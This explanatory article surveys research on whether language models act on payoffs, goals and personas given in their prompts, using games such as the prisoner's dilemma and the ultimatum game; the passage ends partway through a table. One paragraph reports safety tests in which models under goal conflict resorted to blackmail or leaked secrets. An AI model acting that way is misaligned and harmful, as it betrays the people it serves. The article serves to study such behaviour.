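# When language models ignore the incentives their prompts assign them

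## What is a prompted incentive, and when does a model ignore it?

A prompted incentive is a goal, role or payoff that a language model receives only in the text of its prompt. In the last few years, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have begun to use large language models as players in the small strategic games that they used to run with human volunteers. The researcher writes a prompt that gives the rules of the game and what the model gains from each outcome, then asks for a move. The researcher repeats this dozens or hundreds of times and counts the moves.

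Economists who run games with people usually pay them in cash according to how they play. This follows induced value theory, which holds that the experimenter knows what players want if the cash depends on their moves and matters enough to them. Models receive no such payment. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed twelve published experiments on models and found that four described a hypothetical payment in the prompt, six described none, and two described one for only some tasks. The paper also quotes a model that refused the premise: "I cannot participate in surveys nor accept tokens as payment."

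A bare promise of money seems to do very little. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight chores that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a grid. In one version of the prompt they promised $0.50 for each correct answer, and in another they said there was no pay. Average accuracy was 68.6 percent with the promise and 68.1 percent without it. They explain this by saying that a model has no effort to hold back. That probably goes too far, since models that reason before answering can write more or less reasoning, but the result is clear. It does not directly apply to games, however. Both prompts asked the models to be as accurate as possible, so the money gave them no reason to do anything different, whereas a player in a game needs to know the payoffs to tell which move is better.

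Researchers assign incentives mainly through payoff tables, instructed goals and personas. A payoff table, often written out in sentences, lists what each player earns from each combination of moves: "If you choose B and the other player chooses A, you earn 90 points and they earn 10." An instructed goal tells the model what to aim for. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, gave their models the task of "earning as many of your own individual points as possible". A persona describes a character for the model to play, and that character's goals follow from the description. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, gave one player in a climate policy game the persona "You run a major manufacturing conglomerate, balancing profits and public scrutiny." For comparison, they ran the same game with players who had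 a number and no character.

Real prompts mix these. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with instructions adapted from a human experiment. Their standard prompt, which had no extra goal, already combined a set of payoffs, a promise of real money and advice to maximise points. A persona can also contain conflicting incentives. The industrialist above prefers profit but has reason to fear scandals and harsh regulation. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a game's payoff incentive and a cue that instructs, for example, risk aversion as separate signals, which seems the right approach. When someone reports that a model ignored its incentive, it helps to ask which sentence of the prompt it ignored.

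People who test AI systems for safety also use prompted incentives. They want to know a model's disposition, meaning what it tends to do across situations rather than what one prompt makes it do, and in particular whether it will cheat, lie or do harm when that would be to its advantage. So they assign it a goal that bad conduct would serve. This is a form of elicitation, which means setting up a test so that a behaviour will appear if the model is capable of it or inclined to it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave models harmless business goals and access to email in an invented company, then put them under conflicting pressure, such as a change in the company's direction. In some runs, models from every developer in the test resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets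 to competitors. Taylor and Bergen instead used games whose payoffs rewarded misleading the other player, without instructing the models to mislead. Both kinds of test depend on the incentive having its intended effect. If the model ignored the incentive, the evaluator learns little from its good behaviour. Bad behaviour can also be hard to interpret, because a model that reacts strongly to slight cues in the wording may be showing the effect of those cues more than its own disposition.

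### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. A player earns T (temptation) for defecting against someone who cooperates, R (reward) when both cooperate, P (punishment) when both defect, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating against someone who defects. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Lu and colleagues used six sets of payoffs that fit this pattern, including T = 90, R = 65, P = 25 and S = 10. In the table, the first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is the other player's.

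| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 65, 65 | 10, 90 |
| You defect | 90, 10 | 25, 25 |

A best response is the move that earns you the most, given what the other player does. Here, defecting is the best response to either move because it earns you 90 instead of 65 if the other player cooperates, and 25 instead of 10 if they defect.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of moves in which no player can gain by changing only their own move. Formally, a set of moves a\* is an equilibrium if u_i(a_i\*, a_−i\*) ≥ u_i(a_i, a_−i\*) for every player i and every alternative move a_i, where u_i is player i's payoff and a_−i\* is the other players' moves. The only equilibrium in the table is the bottom right cell, where both players defect. If both cooperate, either player could raise their payoff from 65 to 90 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player could go from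 10 to 25 by defecting too. The dilemma is that the players end up with 25 each when they could have had 65 each. Manoranjan and Gaikwad use equilibrium to check whether play fits the payoffs, and they note that it doesn't measure whether the play is desirable.

Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o play the game in sequence, with the second mover seeing the first mover's choice before responding. The second mover still earns more by defecting, whatever the first mover did, but the first mover has to guess how the second will respond. If the first mover expects that nobody will cooperate after a defection, but that a share q of players will return cooperation, then cooperating earns 65q + 10(1 − q) on average and defecting earns a certain 25. A purely selfish first mover should therefore cooperate when q is above about 27 percent.

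Five other games recur in this literature. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the proposed split, in which case both get nothing or next to nothing. In the trust game, one player may hand over some money, which then grows, and the other decides whether to give part of it back or keep it all. In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. Each member does best by giving nothing, even though the group does best if everyone gives. Matching pennies is a game of pure conflict in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. An opponent can exploit any fixed choice, so in equilibrium both players choose at random.

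### Too little response and too much

A model is insensitive if its behaviour stays the same when an assigned incentive changes in a way that should alter it. A model is oversensitive if its behaviour changes when the incentive has not, or changes sharply in response to a slight cue in the prompt. Both definitions depend on what should affect a player's behaviour, which is less obvious than it seems.

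If T in the table above rises from 90 to 200, a selfish player should still defect in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Consistent defection across a dozen versions of that game is therefore no evidence of insensitivity. In the sequential game, changing the payoffs can change the best choice. Under the table's original payoffs, cooperating is worthwhile for a selfish first mover only if the second mover returns cooperation more than 27 percent of the time. Under another set that Lu and colleagues used (T = 90, R = 45, P = 15, S = 10), that threshold falls to 14 percent. A selfish first mover who expects 20 percent should therefore defect under the first set and cooperate under the second. One who makes the same choice under both is insensitive in the sense meant here.

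In matching pennies, suppose one player, Row, wins a larger prize for a match on one particular side. In equilibrium, the opponent, Column, should choose that side less often, while Row's own mixture stays the same. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports experiments on a game of this type. When the Chinese model Qwen3.8 played Column and had to answer at once, it chose Left, the side with the larger prize, in 56.3 percent of replies at one prize level and 52.4 percent at double that level. Google's Gemma 4 went partway toward equilibrium, choosing Left in 32.5 and 28.5 percent of replies. Human players in Column's position often fail to respond too, apparently because they do not expect Row to react to the prize. Whether a player counts as insensitive to an incentive therefore depends on the standard, because a player can fall short of equilibrium while responding sensibly to a mistaken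 view of the opponent.

A player's choices should not depend on the names of the moves, the order in which the prompt presents them, or the language of the instructions. They should not depend on the scale of the payoffs either, since multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the game unchanged. Yet *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that five commercial models changed how often they cooperated when only the scale changed. GPT-4o played alike when Lu and colleagues valued a point at $0.50 and at $5,000, which by the same rule is not a fault. Models are not always oversensitive to irrelevant changes. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, models that reasoned first played nearly the same way across twelve wordings of the prompt when the payoffs favoured one move. Statistical tests found a difference in 3 of 42 comparisons, about as many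 as chance alone would produce.

### Ignored, misunderstood or outweighed

If a change in the incentive changes the best move but the model keeps playing the same way, the model may have ignored the incentive. Two other explanations also fit its moves.

A model that seems to ignore an incentive may have misunderstood it. If it mixes up its own payoffs with the other player's, it is following an incentive, but not the one the researcher assigned. Taylor and Bergen raise a similar possibility about their own data, in which many models behaved much alike in two games with different incentives but similar-looking numbers. Experimenters who work with people guard against misreading by asking comprehension questions before play begins, a simple form of what psychologists call a manipulation check. Wang and colleagues found that nearly all of the twelve model experiments they reviewed had skipped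 this step.

Misunderstanding the game is now a weak explanation for why the strongest models ignore prompted incentives, at least in simple games. *GENSTRAT* (2026), a benchmark of strategic games, scores each decision by its regret, the number of chips it gives up compared with the best available action. In games with a known solution, OpenAI's gpt-6-astra chose an action with zero regret 99 percent of the time. Most other frontier models fell to between 87 and 95 percent on the hardest of those games, which are much harder than a two-by-two payoff table. But much of the research on prompted incentives used older or smaller models, to which these figures do not apply.

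Strictly speaking, a model ignores an incentive when it has the payoffs right but they don't affect its move. Experiments show that models can fail to act on information they have, though the evidence here concerns beliefs about the opponent rather than payoffs. In the coordination game Bach or Stravinsky, two players want to go to the same concert but disagree about which, and people who play it repeatedly tend to take turns. van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 could predict the turn-taking when asked but still chose its own favourite in every round. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found a similar gap between models' internal information and their moves. It decoded what three models represented internally about their opponents and computed the best response to that. The computed moves earned more than the models' own moves in about 95 percent of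 games.

The remaining possibility is that the model took the incentive into account but something else outweighed it. Manoranjan and Gaikwad print the reasoning of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in the role of the industrialist during an economic crisis. It wrote that polluting would bring higher short-term profits, then chose clean production, citing ethics and corporate responsibility. But it also cited future fines and damage to its reputation, even though the game lasts one round. It had no payoff table in that run and had to infer the incentives from a story, so what looks like conscience may partly be a misreading of the game. A written rationale is also uncertain evidence of what produced the choice.

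To summarise GPT-4o's choices, Lu and colleagues fitted an equation in which a player values its own payoff but loses something for every point by which it finishes ahead. They call the weight on that loss guilt, and estimate it at 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for human subjects. In the sequential game, if the first mover has cooperated, the second mover can earn 90 by defecting but finishes 80 points ahead. Leaving out the equation's other terms, for envy and for a moral rule, defecting is worth 90 − 0.61 × 80, or 41.2, with GPT-4o's weight, which is less than the 65 that cooperating is worth. With the human weight, defecting is worth 70.8, which is more than cooperating.

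On this account, the temptation to defect affected GPT-4o's decision, but guilt outweighed it. However, the same equation would also give a large guilt weight to a player who cooperated by habit and ignored the payoffs. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this. They treat the weights as a description of behaviour and suspect that GPT-4o may simply follow a rule of cooperating when it can. Their six sets of payoffs cannot distinguish the two explanations for this decision. With T at 90 and S at 10, guilt of that size favours cooperation as long as R is above 41.2, and the lowest R they used was 45. Guilt also favours cooperation in the two sets with other values of T and S. The guilty player and the habitual one would therefore both return cooperation every time, and GPT-4o did so in 98 percent of cases. Lowering R to 35 would distinguish them, because the guilty player should then defect.

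## Do models play differently when the payoffs change?

The guilt weight of 0.61 comes from an experiment in which Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o play three games and compared its choices with those of 112 people in an earlier study by Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger. The games were the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the trust game and the ultimatum game, each with six sets of payoffs from the human study. Lu and colleagues ran 50 sessions of all 18 combinations, starting a new conversation for each one so that GPT-4o could not remember its earlier choices. GPT-4o had to say what it would do in every position, as first and second mover, and guess how other players would move. They limited each answer to 20 characters, which left no room for it to reason first.

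The table gives the percentage that cooperated in the sequential prisoner's dilemma. The second mover's figures are for replies to a first mover who cooperated.

| T, R, P, S | First mover: people | First mover: GPT-4o | Second mover: people | Second mover: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 45, 15, 10 | 18 | 94 | 15 | 90 |
| 90, 55, 20, 10 | 24 | 98 | 20 | 100 |
| 80, 65, 25, 20 | 35 | 100 | 29 | 100 |
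| 90, 65, 25, 10 | 29 | 94 | 31 | 98 |
| 80, 75, 30, 20 | 43 | 98 | 50 | 98 |
| 90, 75, 30, 10 | 30 | 98 | 40 | 100 |

People cooperated more when cooperation paid better. GPT-4o nearly always cooperated unless the other player had defected, in which case it cooperated only 2 percent of the time. In the trust game, between 18 and 62 percent of people handed over money, depending on the payoffs, while GPT-4o did so in 94 to 100 percent of cases. Lu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's cooperation is largely insensitive to payoffs. Its first-mover cooperation was still 95 percent at $5,000 a point.

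The one clear exception is the ultimatum game, where GPT-4o's choices evidently did change once the payoffs were lopsided enough. The responder got between 15 and 40 points out of 100 by accepting an unequal split, and 10 by rejecting it. GPT-4o accepted at least 96 percent of the time until the split reached 85 to 15, which gave it only five points more than rejecting and left the proposer 70 points ahead. It accepted that split 54 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for people. Acceptance also dropped in three reruns with other instructions or point values, to 54, 64 and 76 percent, so the drop is probably not chance.

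### Guilt or habit?

The equation that Lu and colleagues fitted, which they took from the human study, gives a player's utility as

u = (1 − κ) · E[own payoff] + κ · E[own payoff if the other plays as I do] − α · E[points behind] − β · E[points ahead]

where E is the average the player expects. Here β is guilt, α is envy, and κ is the weight on a Kantian rule of acting as one would want everybody to act. Envy came out at 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.16 for people, and the Kantian weight at 0.05 and 0.10. A separate term for randomness was about four times as large for people, so GPT-4o was far more predictable.

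If we ignore the small Kantian term, a second mover should return cooperation whenever R is greater than T − β(T − S), where β is the guilt weight. For GPT-4o that threshold is 41.2 or 43.4, depending on T and S. Every R in the table is above it, so guilt would produce the same steady cooperation as habit. With the human guilt weight, the thresholds are 70.8 and 65.6, which fall within the experiment's range of R. The payoffs were therefore better suited to changing people's choices than those of a player with GPT-4o's apparent preferences.

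The first mover's choices don't settle the question either. GPT-4o estimated that about two thirds of second movers would return cooperation and about a third would cooperate even after a defection (63 and 32 percent in the first row of the table). With those exact estimates, a selfish player would expect about 32 points from cooperating (0.63 × 45 + 0.37 × 10) and 39 from defecting (0.32 × 90 + 0.68 × 15). By the same calculation, a selfish player should defect in three of the six games, but GPT-4o cooperated at least 94 percent of the time in all three. That rules out simple selfishness but not guilt, because a player who counts the 90 points as 41.2 values defecting at only about 23.

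Some results suggest that GPT-4o takes payoffs into account. It returned cooperation least often when R was 45, only a few points above the guilt threshold. The rate was again lowest at this value when Lu and colleagues raised the value of a point to $50 (80 percent) and to $5,000 (90 percent). In the trust game, GPT-4o returned money 86 and 88 percent of the time when R was 50 and at least 98 percent of the time when R was higher. These results are only weak evidence, because the differences amount to a few answers in 50 and the guilt weight was fitted partly to them.

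Another rerun suggests that GPT-4o was cooperating out of habit. Lu and colleagues had adapted the human instructions to suit a model. When they used the original instructions, GPT-4o cooperated 95 percent of the time after the first mover had defected. Guilt cannot explain that, since cooperating after a defection earns less and leaves the player far behind. The model may have been following a rule of always cooperating, or it may have misread which position the question was about. Either way, the fitted weights describe how GPT-4o played under one version of the instructions.

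Setting R at 35, below the guilt threshold, would separate guilt from habit more directly. Raising the temptation payoff T to 200 would also work. With R at 65 and S at 10, defecting would then be worth 200 − 0.61 × 190, or about 84, to the guilty player, which is more than the 65 from mutual cooperation. Lowering R is the safer test because it keeps the payoffs close to those used to estimate the guilt weight.

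Lu and colleagues also tested two small reasoning models from OpenAI, o3-mini and o4-mini, which played almost the opposite way to GPT-4o. Both cooperated in 0 to 4 percent of cases in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. As proposers in the ultimatum game they nearly always chose the unequal split, and as responders they accepted every offer, including the 15 points that GPT-4o often refused. Within each game, their choices changed as little with the payoffs as GPT-4o's did. They expected so little cooperation from others that defecting was the best response under all six sets of payoffs, so a fixed rule of defecting would have produced the same choices. Better evidence for Lu and colleagues' claim that the models are incentive-sensitive is that they refused to cooperate in two games but accepted every offer in the third, as maximising their own points required.

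### When the other player can refuse

A researcher can also change an incentive by changing the rules. The other player can refuse an offer in the ultimatum game but not in the dictator game, so someone who cares about money has no reason to give more as dictator than as proposer.

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, compared how ten models played the two games. They adapted instructions from a 2011 experiment in villages in north-east India, and varied both the sum to divide, from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and whether the player already had some money. They asked each model 150 times under every condition.

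Only five of the ten models offered more when the other player could refuse: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-3.5 Turbo did the reverse at the largest stake. The other five, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Kimi K1.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more as dictators. Newer models were not reliably better at this, since GPT-3.5 Turbo was the oldest of the ten and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the newest.

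DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the selfish player of economic theory. It almost always gave nothing as dictator. Its most common offer as proposer was one rupee, though it often offered more, and its written reasoning shows why. In one example with 20 rupees to divide, it wrote that a purely rational responder would accept one rupee but that people often reject insulting offers, and it considered offering four or five instead.

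Polachek and colleagues interpret the results for the other five models as a failure to understand the strategic difference between the games. That may be right, but the prompts for the two games differed in more than the rule about refusal. Both stated that the smallest gift would leave the player with the most money, but the ultimatum game prompt added a longer argument that a responder who wanted money should accept anything above zero. A model that accepted this argument would make low offers as proposer. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Kimi K1.5 offered 2 and 6 percent on average, compared with 19 percent for people in the Indian experiment. This doesn't explain why the two models gave more as dictators, when the prompt told them just as plainly that giving would cost them money.

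People in the Indian experiment offered a smaller share when the stakes were larger. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose share fell steadily as the stakes rose, while the other models' shares mostly went up and down. This is hard to call a failure to follow incentives, because multiplying the sum doesn't change which share is best unless the proposer expects responders to be less willing to turn down a large amount. The models also tended to offer less when the prompt said they already had 493 rupees, although that money had no bearing on the game and had made no significant difference to what people offered.

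### Games with a future

When the same two players meet repeatedly, even a selfish player can have good reason to cooperate, because if they defect now, the other player may not cooperate later. How strong that reason is depends on the payoffs and on how likely the game is to continue. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) varied both for Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B.

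Instead of watching whole games, they asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They asked each question 50 times, called the moves L and R, and allowed a single letter as the answer. The replies describe a strategy, whose earnings one can then calculate against any opponent. Most of the models' strategies were close to one of these:

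- *Forgiver* cooperates unless the other player has just exploited it, meaning that it cooperated and the other defected.
- *Grim* cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round.
- *Win-stay, lose-shift* cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round, whichever move that was.

Pal and colleagues first kept the payoffs at T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 and told the models that the game had a 1, 10, 20 or 50 percent chance of ending after each round. Claude played Forgiver and Llama played Grim at all four probabilities. Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative in some situations as the end became more likely, which is the expected direction. GPT-4o's play varied with no steady trend.

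Neither Claude nor Llama responded to the change in incentives, but Claude's strategy, Forgiver, was easier to exploit than Llama's, Grim. At a 50 percent chance of stopping, a game lasts two rounds on average, so a player who always cooperates with Grim expects 2 × 3 = 6 points. Defecting at once earns 5 in the first round and an expected 1 afterwards, which is also 6. Grim therefore gives an opponent no reason to defect at any of the four levels, and Llama had no need to change it. Against Forgiver, an opponent who always defects gets 5, then 1, then 5 again, because Forgiver returns to cooperating after both have defected. At a 50 percent chance of stopping, that is worth about 7.3 points, against 6 for cooperating. Gemini and GPT-5 did adapt, but their strategies were not equilibria at any of these levels.

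In the next experiment, Pal and colleagues varied the cost of cooperating, x, from 0 to 10. Mutual cooperation paid 10, mutual defection paid x, defecting on a cooperator paid 10 + x, and cooperating with a defector paid nothing. Whatever the other player did, defecting earned x more in that round. As the cost rose, four of the five models became less cooperative in at least some situations, though with some reversals. GPT-5 moved furthest in this direction and came close to always defecting at the highest costs. Claude stayed with Forgiver from 0 to 9. At 10, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection paid the same, it switched to copying the other player's last move.

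Keeping the same strategy could greatly reduce a model's payoff here. When x is 8, an opponent who always defects against Forgiver gets 18 and 8 in alternate rounds, an average of 13, while Forgiver averages only 4. Forgiver would get 8 by defecting too. But the loss depends on the opponent. When Pal and colleagues played the models' strategies against one another in 15 tournaments, including ones with different costs and stopping probabilities, Claude's won 12. The other models' strategies were also mostly cooperative, and Forgiver does well against cooperators.

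Players have a stronger incentive to defect in a round they know is the last, because no later cooperation is at stake. Pal and colleagues had the models play one another for ten rounds. When they told the models that the game would last *at least* ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When they said *exactly* ten, GPT-5 defected in the final round of all its games, while the other four models still cooperated to the end. Defecting in a known last round earns more points whatever the opponent does, so if the four models were only maximizing points, no belief about the opponent could justify their cooperation. The result might still reflect a preference for fairness, as with GPT-4o's apparent guilt.

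Models also respond to payoffs in other repeated games. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large were all more selfish on average under harsh prisoner's dilemma payoffs than under conventional ones, and more cooperative under mild ones. Given this and Pal and colleagues' results on the cost of cooperating, GPT-4o can probably use a payoff table. Its flat play in Lu and colleagues' experiment is probably due in part to the one-shot games and the narrow range of payoffs.

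The evidence on the length of the game is more mixed. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) raised the chance of another round in a repeated trust game from 70 to 95 percent. Most models earned the most when that chance was about 92.5 percent, and cooperation was near its highest there too. Above that, a longer expected game helped some models and hurt others. In theory, selfish players should generally find cooperation easier to sustain when they expect the game to last longer. The models' play did change with the expected length, but not in the way theory predicts.

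### Taking the goal out of the prompt

Pal and colleagues' basic prompt said that the final reward was the total number of points, but did not tell the models to maximize it. When they added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini switched to almost always defecting. They tried this only with the original payoffs, so it is unclear whether Claude would also have started to respond to how many points it gave up by cooperating. Lu and colleagues found a weaker effect when they described GPT-4o as purely self-interested, which lowered its cooperation rate as first mover to 66 percent.

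Wang and colleagues instead removed the incentive. They had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small open models divide a series of 25 budgets. In one version, each model split 100 points between two investments, only one of which would pay out. In the standard prompt, the researchers promised a payoff based on one of the 25 decisions and told the model to maximise it. In the alternative, they dropped the payment and asked for "solutions that you like most". In a second version, the models divided points between themselves and another player.

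The change barely affected how consistent the choices were. Wang and colleagues measured consistency with an index that reaches 1 when one stable set of preferences could explain every choice. GPT-4o's score on the investment task fell by 0.004, and the other models' scores did not change substantially.

This is weaker evidence of insensitivity than it sounds. GPT-4o had scored 1.000 with the incentive in place, so it had no room to improve. The index also doesn't measure what a model prefers, so a model that kept everything for itself under one prompt and gave everything away under the other could score 1 both times. The test does show that these models did not need a promise of payment to choose coherently.

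Raising the stakes had a larger effect on Qwen2.5-7B, one of the small models. When Wang and colleagues multiplied the returns on the investment task by 1,000, which should have made no difference, the model's score fell from 0.980 to 0.802.

Even an explicit instruction to earn as much as possible doesn't always produce selfish play. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network of about 600 players. They told every player "Your goal is to maximize your own ECUs" (the experiment's currency). A player earned 10 ECUs from each cooperating neighbour by defecting, or 7 by cooperating, and nothing from neighbours who defected.

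Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared nine open models under these identical incentives. The models cooperated at very different rates, and Qwen3 32B cooperated the most. Llama 4 came closest to the human players of an earlier experiment, and the researchers used it for the rest of their study. It cooperated in 24 to 36 percent of rounds, depending on the network, while people cooperated in 29 to 41 percent.

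Several features of the game help explain that. Under these payoffs, a player facing a defector earns the same by cooperating as by defecting. The prompt also stated that both players would earn more together if both cooperated. It described the neighbours as human, which Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues report had a substantial effect.

Comparing fixed networks with networks that changed every round is more telling. Players have less reason to build cooperation with neighbours they are about to lose. People cooperated less when their neighbours changed, on both network shapes in the study. With changing neighbours, Llama 4's cooperation rate fell from 29 to 24 percent on the regular grid but rose from 31 to 36 percent on the irregular network. The model may not have detected the difference, since each prompt after the first reported only the previous round.

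### Older and newer models

Much of the evidence for indiscriminate cooperation comes from models that are small or now old. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) tested five small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, over 100 rounds. When partners changed between rounds, people cooperated 28.5 percent of the time, while several of the models cooperated more than 80 percent of the time. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 responded to the probability of another round. GPT-3.5 also barely responded to the reward for cooperating.

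Among the newer models, GPT-5 responded to how much it gave up by cooperating, the chance that the game would stop, and whether it was the last round. GPT-5.1 offered more when the other player could refuse. Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 did less well on the same tests, so the newer models have not all improved equally.

Newer models can also be very cooperative. Anwar and Georgalos had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.2, with T = 37, R = 30, P = 17, S = 0 and an 80 percent chance of another round. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 90 percent of games and rarely defected first. When its partner defected, it punished them for longer than people did.

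That is sensible play for a selfish player who expects the partner to retaliate. With five rounds expected, steady cooperation earns 150 points, while defecting at once against a partner who then defects in every later round earns 37 + 4 × 17, or 105. Anwar and Georgalos did not vary the payoffs or the chance of another round, so their experiment cannot show whether GPT-5.2 was responding to these incentives or would have cooperated anyway. Against the same partner, cooperation earns less than defection once the chance of another round drops below 35 percent, so running the game at 20 percent would be a simple test.

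## Do models react to changes that leave the game the same?

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number changes only the units, so theory predicts no change in behaviour. This makes rescaling an unusually clean test for oversensitivity.

The proof is short. Let u(a) be a player's payoff from a move a, and replace it with u′(a) = λu(a) + c, where λ is positive and c is any constant. For any two moves a and b, and whatever the player expects the others to do,

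E[u′(a)] − E[u′(b)] = λ(E[u(a)] − E[u(b)])

The difference between the two moves gets larger or smaller but keeps its sign. The player therefore prefers the same moves as before and has the same best responses, so the equilibria stay the same too. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 90, 65, 25 and 10:

- Original payoffs: 90 > 65 and 25 > 10, so defecting is the best response to either move.
- Payoffs times ten: 900 > 650 and 250 > 100, so defecting is still the best response to either move.

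This holds only if the stated payoffs are all the player cares about. Suppose someone minds betraying a partner as much as losing 30 points, however much is at stake. They cooperate with a cooperator under the original payoffs, where defecting would gain them only 25 points, but they defect when the payoffs are ten times as large and the gain is 250. The guilt that Lu and colleagues estimated for GPT-4o is instead proportional to the gap in points, so it also grows tenfold. A player with this kind of guilt should ignore the change of scale, just as a selfish one would.

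### Ten sizes of the same dilemma

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* tested five commercial models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, each playing against a copy of itself. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, gave the payoffs as penalties and told the model to keep its total as low as possible. The penalty was 0 for defecting on a cooperator, 2 if both cooperated, 6 if both defected and 10 for cooperating with a defector.

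The researchers multiplied these penalties by each of ten scales, from 0.01 to 1,000. They wrote the prompt in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, and told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. They ran 40 games for every combination of model, scale and language, a total of 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions. The table gives the percentage of decisions that were cooperative at six of the scales, and the lowest and highest percentages across all ten.

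| Model | ×0.01 | ×0.1 | ×0.5 | ×1 | ×2 | ×100 | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 38 | 43 | 45 | 44 | 41 | 37, 45 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44 | 54 | 60 | 58 | 64 | 66 | 44, 68 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79 | 69 | 80 | 77 | 71 | 73 | 68, 87 |
| Qwen3 235B | 48 | 49 | 43 | 42 | 43 | 40 | 40, 49 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27 | 44 | 63 | 81 | 91 | 65 | 27, 91 |
| Average of the five | 48 | 51 | 58 | 61 | 63 | 57 | 48, 63 |

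All five models changed their play by more than chance would explain. Grok changed most, cooperating 27 percent of the time at the smallest scale and 91 percent when the penalties were twice their original size. Claude changed least, staying between 37 and 45 percent.

The average hides much of this because the models often moved in opposite directions. Between the two smallest scales, GPT-5.4 Nano's cooperation rose by 10 points and Gemini's fell by 10, so the two changes cancelled out in the average. Across all ten scales, cooperation rates were negatively correlated in six of the ten pairs of models. Most of the remaining movement in the average comes from Grok. Without it, the average of the other four models ranges only from 53 to 59 percent, although GPT-5.4 Nano's rate varied by 24 points. Running more games would make the average more precise, but it wouldn't make it a better description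 of any one model.

Claude's apparent stability also comes partly from averaging across languages. Between the smallest scale and twice the original penalties, its cooperation fell from 65 to 43 percent in French and rose from 35 to 56 percent in Arabic. Grok's range was widest in English, where its cooperation rose from 14 percent at the smallest scale to 100 percent at ten times the original penalties. Qwen in French stayed between 33 and 41 percent. Someone who tested only one model in one language could therefore have found almost perfect invariance or almost none.

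These shifts don't look like reactions to how much is at stake. Grok cooperated 88 percent of the time at ten times the original penalties, 65 percent at a hundred times and over 86 percent at a thousand times. A player who cared about the size of the penalties would be unlikely to cooperate less and then more as they grew. Most of the large shifts also came at or below the original scale, where the penalties were small numbers or fractions. In experiments with people, raising the stakes usually has a modest effect, which tends to run in one direction within a given game and appears mainly when the sums are large compared with the players' income.

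A player that makes more mistakes when little is at stake might have a sensible reason to respond to the scale of the payoffs. The researchers calculated what would happen in a population whose members copy more successful players, and do so more reliably when the difference in payoffs is larger. As the penalties grew, unconditional defectors went from 27 percent of that population to all of it. In the models' games, the share of players whose moves most resembled unconditional defection fell from 44 to 28 percent. Making more mistakes at low stakes would therefore have led the models to defect more as the penalties grew, at least if they were playing selfishly.

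The numbers in the prompt seem to matter from the first round, when a model has seen only the instructions. Grok's cooperation in that round varied by 76 points across the scales. The format of the numbers explains little, at least for Gemini. Writing a penalty with three decimal places instead of two changed its cooperation by about one point, while going from a tenth of the original penalties to the full amount changed it by about ten. Fractional payoffs may still be unfamiliar to the models, whatever their format. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment can't identify the cause.

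Lu and colleagues rescaled the game differently. They left the points in the payoff table alone and changed what a point was worth, and they saw no change in GPT-4o between $0.50 and $5,000 a point. It would be useful to know whether Grok also ignores the exchange rate. If it does, that would suggest it reacts more to the printed table than to the value of the outcome.

Three of the five models are their makers' small, cheap versions, and the Grok version does not reason before answering. A larger model that reasons might well treat the scale as irrelevant, but this experiment didn't include one.

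### When "selfish" players cooperate more

Each player's prompt contained a one-line persona, either "You are cooperative." or "You are selfish." If the personas worked as expected, the cooperative players should have cooperated more. The table gives their cooperation rate minus that of the selfish players, in percentage points.

| Model | ×0.01 and ×0.1 | The eight larger scales |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
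| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
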